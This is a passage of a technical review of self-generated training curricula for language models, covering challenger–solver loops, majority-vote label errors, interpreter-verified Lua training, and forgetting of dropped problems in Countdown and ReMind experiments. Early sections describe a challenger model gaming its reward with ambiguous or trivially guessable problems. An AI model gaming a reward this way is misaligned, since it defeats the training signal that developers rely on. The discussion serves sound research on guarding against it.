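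A well-trained challenger would respond by writing harder problems, which would keep more clear ones in the pool. But the reward also encourages it to write more ambiguous problems. Before the repetition penalty, the two-reading problem earns an average of 0.75, while the clear problem with a 90% success rate earns 0.2. Leaving out a condition is also probably easier than writing a sound problem at exactly the right difficulty.

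Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also acts as quality control, because low agreement often indicates a flawed problem or an unreliable label. The filter removes problems on which no answer gets three votes, but it keeps problems whose votes split evenly between two readings, because that level of agreement is in the middle of the range it accepts.

Clear problems can get wrong labels too. Suppose the correct answer is 8, but four of ten attempts give 6, three give 8 and the other three each give a different answer. The problem enters the pool with the label 6, and GRPO then makes the correct answer less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the wrong answer then wins more votes after each update. It also found that the majority answer is wrong sharply more often on harder problems, so a challenger that writes harder problems will get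 worse labels even if every problem is clear.

A majority vote can be wrong even when every rollout agrees. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about video and gets its labels by executing programs, so it could check how often a vote would have been wrong. In 7,420 groups of eight rollouts, the majority answer was wrong 52.5% of the time. In 26.3% of all groups, at least one rollout had the right answer but lost the vote, and in 14.8% all eight agreed on the same wrong answer. R-Zero's filter would discard the unanimous groups as too easy, so training would never correct the solver's errors on them.

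### Checking the answers and changing the challenger

One response is to get evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that a tool-based check supports. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* trains a parser to describe an image and checks the description claim by claim, then uses templates to write questions and compute answers from the description. A mistake in the description about an object's color or position can still produce a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues' A-RSI doesn't need to derive a description from the image, because the same program draws the image and computes the answer.

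*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a different source of answers depending on the task. If checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, the method uses a majority vote. If checking is much easier, as in programming, the model that writes the problem also writes test cases and earns a reward when the solver passes some but not all of them.

Other methods have the model check itself. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the policy votes on a label, then acts as a verifier and examines solutions that reached the winning answer. This can catch a popular mistake, but only if the policy recognizes its own error when verifying. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, and labels the solver's response to a task as better than the challenger's. An independent evaluator agreed with these labels in more than 60% of comparisons in every round, where guessing would give 50%.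 As the tasks became harder, both models struggled and the difference in quality between their responses shrank, so harder tasks are a problem for preference labels too.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) changes the challenger's reward by adding a term for disagreement between several variants of the solver, alongside uncertainty within the pooled answers. Variants may disagree because a problem tests something that only some of them have learned, which would make the problem useful. But the new term would also reward an ambiguous problem if the variants disagreed because they read it differently.

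*R-Diverse* (2026) attributes stalled training to repetition. R-Zero compares only the wording of problems within a batch, so the challenger can return to old types of problem in later rounds or test the same skill in new words. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives the challenger human examples. It reports stable training with 1% to 5% of the human data, so unlike R-Zero, it needs a little outside data.

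Correct answers alone don't guarantee useful problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes coding tasks for itself and a code executor checks them, so a wrong majority answer can't become the label. But *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger can still reach its target solve rate with problems that teach the solver nothing useful. For example, it could ask whether the last digit of a huge calculation is odd or even. A solver that can't do the calculation would guess correctly half the time, so even with verified answers, the problem would appear to be exactly at the edge of the solver's ability when there is nothing to learn from it. The paper recommends limits on self-play and strong grounding, such as tying problems to real material.

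### S4: an interpreter supplies the answers

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) uses a proposer that earns no reward, so it has no incentive to exploit the selection rule. S4 is the fourth in a series of experiments by Schröder, the sole author, who registered the success criteria before each run.

The model is Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off. It writes programs about sections of the manual for Lua 5.1, a small programming language, and predicts what each program will print. For example, a program that repeats "ab" three times prints "ababab". The Lua interpreter runs every program, and the program's output becomes the label.

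The model makes four predictions for each program, and the program joins the training pool if at least one prediction is wrong. If each prediction is right with probability p, the chance of joining is 1 − p⁴, which is 94% at p = 0.5, 34% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. Programs that the model never predicts correctly always join.

Under GRPO, those programs would produce no update. S4 instead uses supervised training to teach the model to reproduce the interpreter's output, so the model gets a correct example even when all its own attempts fail. The filter therefore doesn't need to find mixed groups. But it can still admit programs that no model could learn from. In Lua, for instance, printing a table displays a memory address, which a model can't predict.

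The first round collects 300 programs, the second adds 600 and the third adds 1,200. Each round trains a new adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the original model using the whole pool. The resulting model proposes and selects the programs for the next round. Only the data carries over between rounds. Because old programs stay in the pool, S4 avoids the forgetting that dropping solved problems can cause. Schröder repeated the procedure in four independent *lineages* with different random seeds.

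### Two exams, two results

The original exam had 889 Lua programs from 25 templates. Schröder had picked programs that the base model failed in all four attempts, although it answered 12 of them under S4's test conditions. The four lineages' average rose to about 116 correct answers after the first round, 169 after the second and 219 after the third. A model passed a round if it beat its predecessor in a significance test on individual items. The criterion required three of the four lineages to pass all three rounds, and all four did.

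Schröder had designed S4 after seeing the earlier series' results on this exam, so he made a new one with 2,340 programs from 78 templates. This time he did not select programs by whether the base model failed them.

| Training data | Programs | Fresh exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 8.3 |
| S4, round 1 | 300 | 8.7 |
| S4, round 2 | 900 | 13.8 |
| S4, round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7 |
| Proposed by the base model | 900 | 12.4 |
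| Proposed by the base model | 2,100 | 14.6 |

The first round's gain of 0.4 points has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.3, so it may be zero. No lineage passed that round, so S4 missed its registered criteria on the fresh exam. The second round added 5.0 points (interval 2.6 to 7.9) and the third added 2.9 (1.1 to 5.0).

The original exam overstated the improvement from the first round mainly because it contained almost no programs that the base model had already answered correctly, so it could show almost no losses. On the fresh exam, the base model answered 194 programs correctly and missed 2,146. After the first round, the new models on average got about 72 of those 194 wrong and about 82 of the others right, a net gain of about 10. An exam made up only of the programs the base model had missed would have shown the 82 gains and none of the losses.

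Selection doesn't explain everything, though. Of the programs the base had missed, the first-round models answered about 12% on the original exam and 3.8% on the fresh one. The original exam's templates may have been closer to what the models practiced, and repeated use of that exam may have shaped the method to suit it.

### The matched-data control

The results on the fresh exam show that training helped, but not that the model had to keep updating its own problems. To test whether updating was necessary, Schröder had the base model in four new lineages propose and select 2,100 programs with the same filter, then trained on all of them at once. The result was 14.6%, compared with 16.7% for three rounds of S4.

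The difference of 2.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, and Schröder calls it inconclusive. The static pool produced an improvement of 6.3 points, three quarters of S4's 8.4. Increasing the number of programs from the base model from 900 to 2,100 added 2.2 points. Much of the apparent improvement from one round to the next could therefore come from having a larger pool.

The control used as much data as S4 but less compute. S4 used 825 training steps over its three rounds, and the control used 525. The final S4 model also trained for 525 steps, so the other 300 helped it only by producing models that chose better data. Choosing that data also took more attempts. Between 84% and 93% of the base model's proposals qualified for the pool, but by the third round only 47% to 54% did. At those rates, S4 needs roughly 3,600 proposals to collect 2,100 programs and the base model needs about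 2,400, with four predictions per proposal.

Even if the 2.1-point difference is real, its source is unclear because the later models both write the programs and determine which are difficult. Schröder suggests separating these roles, for example by having the base model write programs and a later model select them.

R-Zero has no equivalent control. Its run with an untrained challenger tests whether training the challenger helps, but not whether the second and third rounds do better than a larger pool of problems from the first round would.

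### Items lost between rounds

Even when the total rises, the models also get many programs wrong that earlier versions got right. On the original exam, the third-round models missed 28%, 30%, 14% and 19% of the programs that their predecessors had answered correctly, even though they had trained on all the same data and more. They correctly answered between 9.5% and 14% of the programs that their predecessors had missed, a much larger group.

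To see how much of this was due to chance, Schröder retrained the third-round models on the same data with new random seeds. Average accuracy on the fresh exam hardly changed, at 16.9%. But each retrained model missed 55 to 57 programs that the original had answered correctly, about 14% of an average model's correct answers. Training noise can therefore account for much of the loss between rounds.

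It also weakens the evidence of success on the original exam. One retrained model beat its original by 87 items to 57, which would have passed the registered test, even though both had learned from the same data. Passing the test shows that two particular models differ, but not that the procedure improves them. The test also treats programs from the same template as independent. When Schröder accounted for the shared templates, only one or two of the four lineages, depending on the form of the test, still showed a clear gain in the third round of the original exam.

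### Where the loop showed no gain

S4 improved direct predictions, in which the model answers without first working through the program. With its reasoning mode on, the untrained model answered at least 47.3% of the fresh exam correctly, compared with S4's 16.7%. S4 therefore didn't teach the model anything beyond what it could already do by reasoning.

The earlier series had also been less successful. One used reinforcement learning on programs the model sometimes solved, and in the first round gained only two to four items per lineage on the original exam. Another used the interpreter's labels but continued training the same adapter, and only two of four lineages passed every round. The share of proposals its models got wrong fell from 89% to 44%, so less of the new material was useful. S4 changed the filter, the amount of data and the starting weights all at once, so it isn't clear which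 change mattered.

Schröder also tried the wider training system on software tasks in code repositories. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's verified solutions solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks over three runs, compared with 20 for its base. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), though a test this small could easily miss a modest improvement. Because a stronger model supplied the solutions, the experiment didn't test training on self-written answers.

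A 27-billion-parameter agent trained for two rounds on its own experience did no better than its base model on the one measurement taken. The base model already solved about nine in ten of the exam tasks, which left little room to improve. Schröder also lists small datasets, truncated training records and failures in the test software as possible reasons for the null results.

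## Forgetting what has left the pool: experiments on the Countdown puzzle

Most refreshing methods stop drawing a problem, or draw it less often, once the policy solves it every time. This assumes that the policy will still solve it later, but the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can lower the pass rate on another. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this negative interference and reports that it increases as training progresses.

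*ReSI-Math* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Qwen3-VL-8B trained on one problem at a time. Retraining on an earlier problem raised correct rollouts on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16. On related problems the model had already mastered, correct rollouts fell from 64 to 23 out of 64, a drop far too large to be sampling noise. Ordinary batches mix many problems, so they should cause less damage.

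A solved problem that stays in the pool has no effect on the update until the policy starts to fail it. The update then pushes the problem's pass rate back up. A problem that has left the pool gets no correction, and its failures don't appear in the training reward. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, kept optimizing on a fixed pool after the policy had learned it. This exposed deterioration that the paper warns a changing mix of tasks can conceal.

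### Reviewing solved problems

The best measurements come from Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 123,000 reasoning problems with images that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on 700 validation problems leveled off after about 100 steps, but the policy kept getting more of the problems it had once solved wrong. By the end of training, at step 450, it had solved about 500 of the validation problems at some point and was getting roughly 190 of those wrong.

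That count exaggerates the loss, since a problem that the policy solves half the time will often look forgotten. Qin and colleagues also made 64 attempts at each problem before and after training, which gives a more reliable comparison. The untrained model solved 460 of the problems at least once. GRPO lowered the pass rate on 91 of these, although the average pass rate over all 700 problems rose from 27% to 49%. Some of the 91 declines may still be due to chance.

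The remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of solved problems. When all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, the problem joins the queue with 25% probability. Every fifth step, the 25 problems that have waited longest replace new ones in the batch of 256, and the policy attempts them again. Problems with eight correct rollouts leave the queue, while the others contribute to the update and return to the end of the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of the training problems and do not increase the number of rollouts.

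| Training | Average on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO, 2% random review of solved problems | 62.40 |
| GRPO, 2% random review of all problems seen | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind, 2% review | 64.06 |
| GRPO with ReMind, 10% review | 62.83 |

Reviewing random problems the policy had seen achieved 70% of ReMind's gain, slightly more than reviewing random problems it had solved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing problems a second time, whether or not the policy had mastered them. But training longer with GRPO helped less, reaching 49.7% on the validation problems after a second epoch, compared with 53.9% after one epoch of ReMind.

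The gain is also surprisingly large for such a small change. In one log of 1,275 reviews, only 21% produced a mixed group, so reviewed problems that affected the update made up about 0.4% of the training data. Three more ReMind runs scored between 64.16 and 64.21, but the GRPO score comes from a single run and may be unusually low. Adding ReMind to VCRL, a method that favors problems with high variance in reward, raised the average by only 1.54 points, from 63.42 to 64.96.

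The 21% that Qin and colleagues present as evidence of partial forgetting could also come from a policy that hadn't changed. If a problem's true pass rate is 97%, eight attempts will include at least one failure 22% of the time. A problem can enter the queue after a lucky group and then appear to have regressed at its next review.

Their experiment on the timing of reviews avoids this difficulty. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They compared how many problems the policy still solved in all 16 attempts. The unreviewed problems had fallen further behind when the delay was longer. Lucky groups at the start would affect both arms equally, so they can't explain the gap. But a review also trains the policy, so part of the gap may come from improvement on the reviewed problems.

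### Easy-problem pools and other safeguards

Xiaomi used a similar safeguard when it trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to *MiMo* (2025), it moved problems with perfect pass rates into a separate easy pool, which it sampled with a probability of 10%. In preliminary studies, removing these problems altogether had made the policy updates unstable. The report gives no figures for the instability and doesn't measure forgetting, so it is weaker evidence than the review experiments. The 1% chance of return in *Nemotron-Cascade* serves a similar purpose.

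*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) proposes re-testing solved problems on a schedule and returning to training any that the policy now fails. In its experiment, the trainer was set to re-test one solved problem every ten steps, but no problem reached the solved pool in 250 steps, so re-testing was never used. The rule for entering that pool may have been too strict, since it required a pass rate of exactly 1. If the rule used the smoothed pass rate that the trainer tracked, a problem with any earlier failure could never qualify.

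*MCPO* (2026) instead restrains the updates themselves, by penalizing changes in the policy's output distribution on mastered problems from one update to the next. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 61.30%, about a point above GRPO and almost three points below ReMind.

Forgetting can also be mild. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on increasingly difficult levels of math. Replaying examples from every earlier level, instead of only the previous one, reduced forgetting by 34%, but this was a drop of only 0.0038, from about 0.011.

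### Countdown and its levels of difficulty

In Countdown, the model receives a few numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 46, one answer is 25 + 3 × 7. The verifier evaluates the expression and checks that it uses the given numbers correctly, so it can accept any valid solution without a stored answer.

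Each extra number makes the search much larger. If you count every order, bracketing and choice of operations, there are 192 ways to combine three numbers, 7,680 ways to combine four and 430,080 ways to combine five. Many of these are equivalent, and some targets have more solutions than others, but the count of numbers is still a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the policy. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a policy has lost its skill at easy puzzles, even if the trainer rarely draws them anymore.

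### An adaptive sampler that fell below the baseline

*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 student project by Li for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University, reports a much larger loss. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for 100 steps with three ways of choosing puzzles. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, so unanimous groups provide no training signal, as in GRPO. The study is small and unreviewed, with one random seed and 50 test puzzles.

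The baseline drew three- and four-number puzzles uniformly. The fixed schedule used only three-number puzzles for the first 50 steps and the full mixture afterward. The adaptive sampler gave each puzzle it had already drawn a weight of 0.05 + p(1−p), where p is a running estimate of the pass rate. A puzzle with an estimated pass rate of one half was therefore six times as likely to be drawn as a solved one.

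| Sampling | All puzzles (%) | Three numbers (%) | Four numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 53.0 | 74.2 | 33.4 |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 56.2 | 76.8 | 37.3 |
| Adaptive | 39.3 | 54.9 | 24.8 |

Li concludes that the adaptive sampler stopped rehearsing easy puzzles and the policy forgot them, while the fixed schedule succeeded because it kept them. But uniform sampling also keeps them, so this can't explain why the fixed schedule did better than the baseline. That lead of 3.2 points is equivalent to fewer than two of the 50 puzzles. (The project's conclusion gives it as 9 points, which contradicts its own results.)

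The adaptive result doesn't fit the explanation well either. If the policy had forgotten easy puzzles because it was practicing harder ones, accuracy on four-number puzzles should have stayed the same or improved. Instead, accuracy fell by about 26% of its baseline value at both levels, which looks more like a run that went badly overall.

The adaptive sampler may also have had few opportunities to skip solved puzzles. It gave a weight of 4 to every puzzle it hadn't yet drawn, at least 13 times the weight of any it had. The run drew 12,800 puzzles, while the standard collection contains about 490,000 with three or four numbers. If Li used the whole collection, more than 99% of draws were new puzzles even at the end of the run, and the sampler behaved almost exactly like the baseline. Even with a pool of only 25,600, at least 93% of the final draws would have been new. Li acknowledges that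 the high weight made sampling nearly uniform early in training.

A direct test would add solved puzzles back to the adaptive sampler and see whether accuracy recovers. Li recommends this but didn't run it.

### Returning to levels and keeping them

Other students on the course used the same small model to try schedules that guard against forgetting. One project treated puzzles with two, three and four numbers as separate levels and tracked a fast and a slow moving average of the success rate at each. The scheduler more often chose levels where the two averages were furthest apart in either direction, so it would return to a level that the policy was learning or forgetting. It reserved 10% of the draws to keep every level in use.

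After 200 steps, two versions of this scheduler averaged 68.5% and 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for uniform sampling. Each was run once and tested on 150 puzzles, so these differences could be noise. Two fixed schedules in the same project almost stopped drawing two-number puzzles by the end. Models trained with them still solved 94.3% and 96.5% of those puzzles, compared with 99.6% under uniform sampling, and did better than uniform sampling on three-number puzzles. If this was forgetting, it was much milder than the drop Li reports.

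The better of the two adaptive versions lost a skill that its scheduler didn't track. The students tested it on five-number puzzles, which it never trained on. After 160 steps, it solved 25.8% of them at least once in 16 attempts. After 200 steps, it solved only 2.2%, less than the 9.2% it solved before reinforcement learning. At step 200, only 1.4% of its answers used five numbers. A scheduler that measures success rates only on puzzles in the pool can't detect this kind of loss.

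A second project sorted 18,432 puzzles into three tiers by the starting model's average reward. Training began with the easiest tier and added the next when the policy's success rate on held-out puzzles passed a threshold. No tier was ever removed. Accuracy reached 66.0%, compared with 63.1% for uniform sampling. A schedule that kept old tiers but added new ones at fixed times reached only 63.7%, so keeping old tiers was not enough for a clear gain. The thresholds were so low that each tier unlocked almost as soon as the rules allowed. Because no run removed the old tiers, these results don't establish how much keeping them helped.

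In a third project, training moved permanently to a harder main tier once the average reward was high enough. One early version set its initial average from the first batch, on which the already trained model did very well, so the schedule reached the hardest tier at step 2. The reward then fell almost to zero, and the final model solved nothing. A corrected version reached 42.6%, below the 46.8% of ordinary training, but the two runs also differed in batch size and other settings.

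### Auditing dropped problems

Under any of these schedules, problems that have left the pool still need to be tested. Qin and colleagues tested problems that had passed a review and left ReMind's queue. At a later checkpoint, the policy failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5% of the problems that had left by step 200. The policy trained with ordinary GRPO failed at least once on 15.3% of the same problems. This comparison is biased toward ReMind, because its own run determined which problems counted as solved. Sending such problems back for more reviews within the same 2% budget didn't help, and the benchmark average fell slightly, from 64.06 to 63.78.

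A developer can run a simpler audit with any refreshing method. When problems leave the pool, the developer sets aside a random sample of, say, 200 and never trains on them again. The policy immediately attempts each one eight more times to set a baseline, because the perfect group that led to its removal may have been lucky. The developer then repeats the test every 50 steps with the same verifier and response limit.

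If the average pass rate starts at 97%, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a two-point fall would be unlikely to arise by chance. Each test takes 1,600 rollouts. Qin and colleagues' run used 2,048 rollouts per step, so testing every 50 steps in a run of that size would add less than 2% to the number of rollouts generated. If the pass rate falls, the developer can re-test the other dropped problems and return to the pool those that the policy now fails, while keeping the audit sample out of training.

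A single audit can make a temporary loss look lasting. In Li's fixed schedule, the policy gave no answer in 22% of attempts at step 69, shortly after the harder puzzles were introduced, but in only 2.9% at step 100. The five-number result is a reason to include in the audit some problems that were never in the pool, since a policy can lose a skill it had before while still solving everything it trained on.
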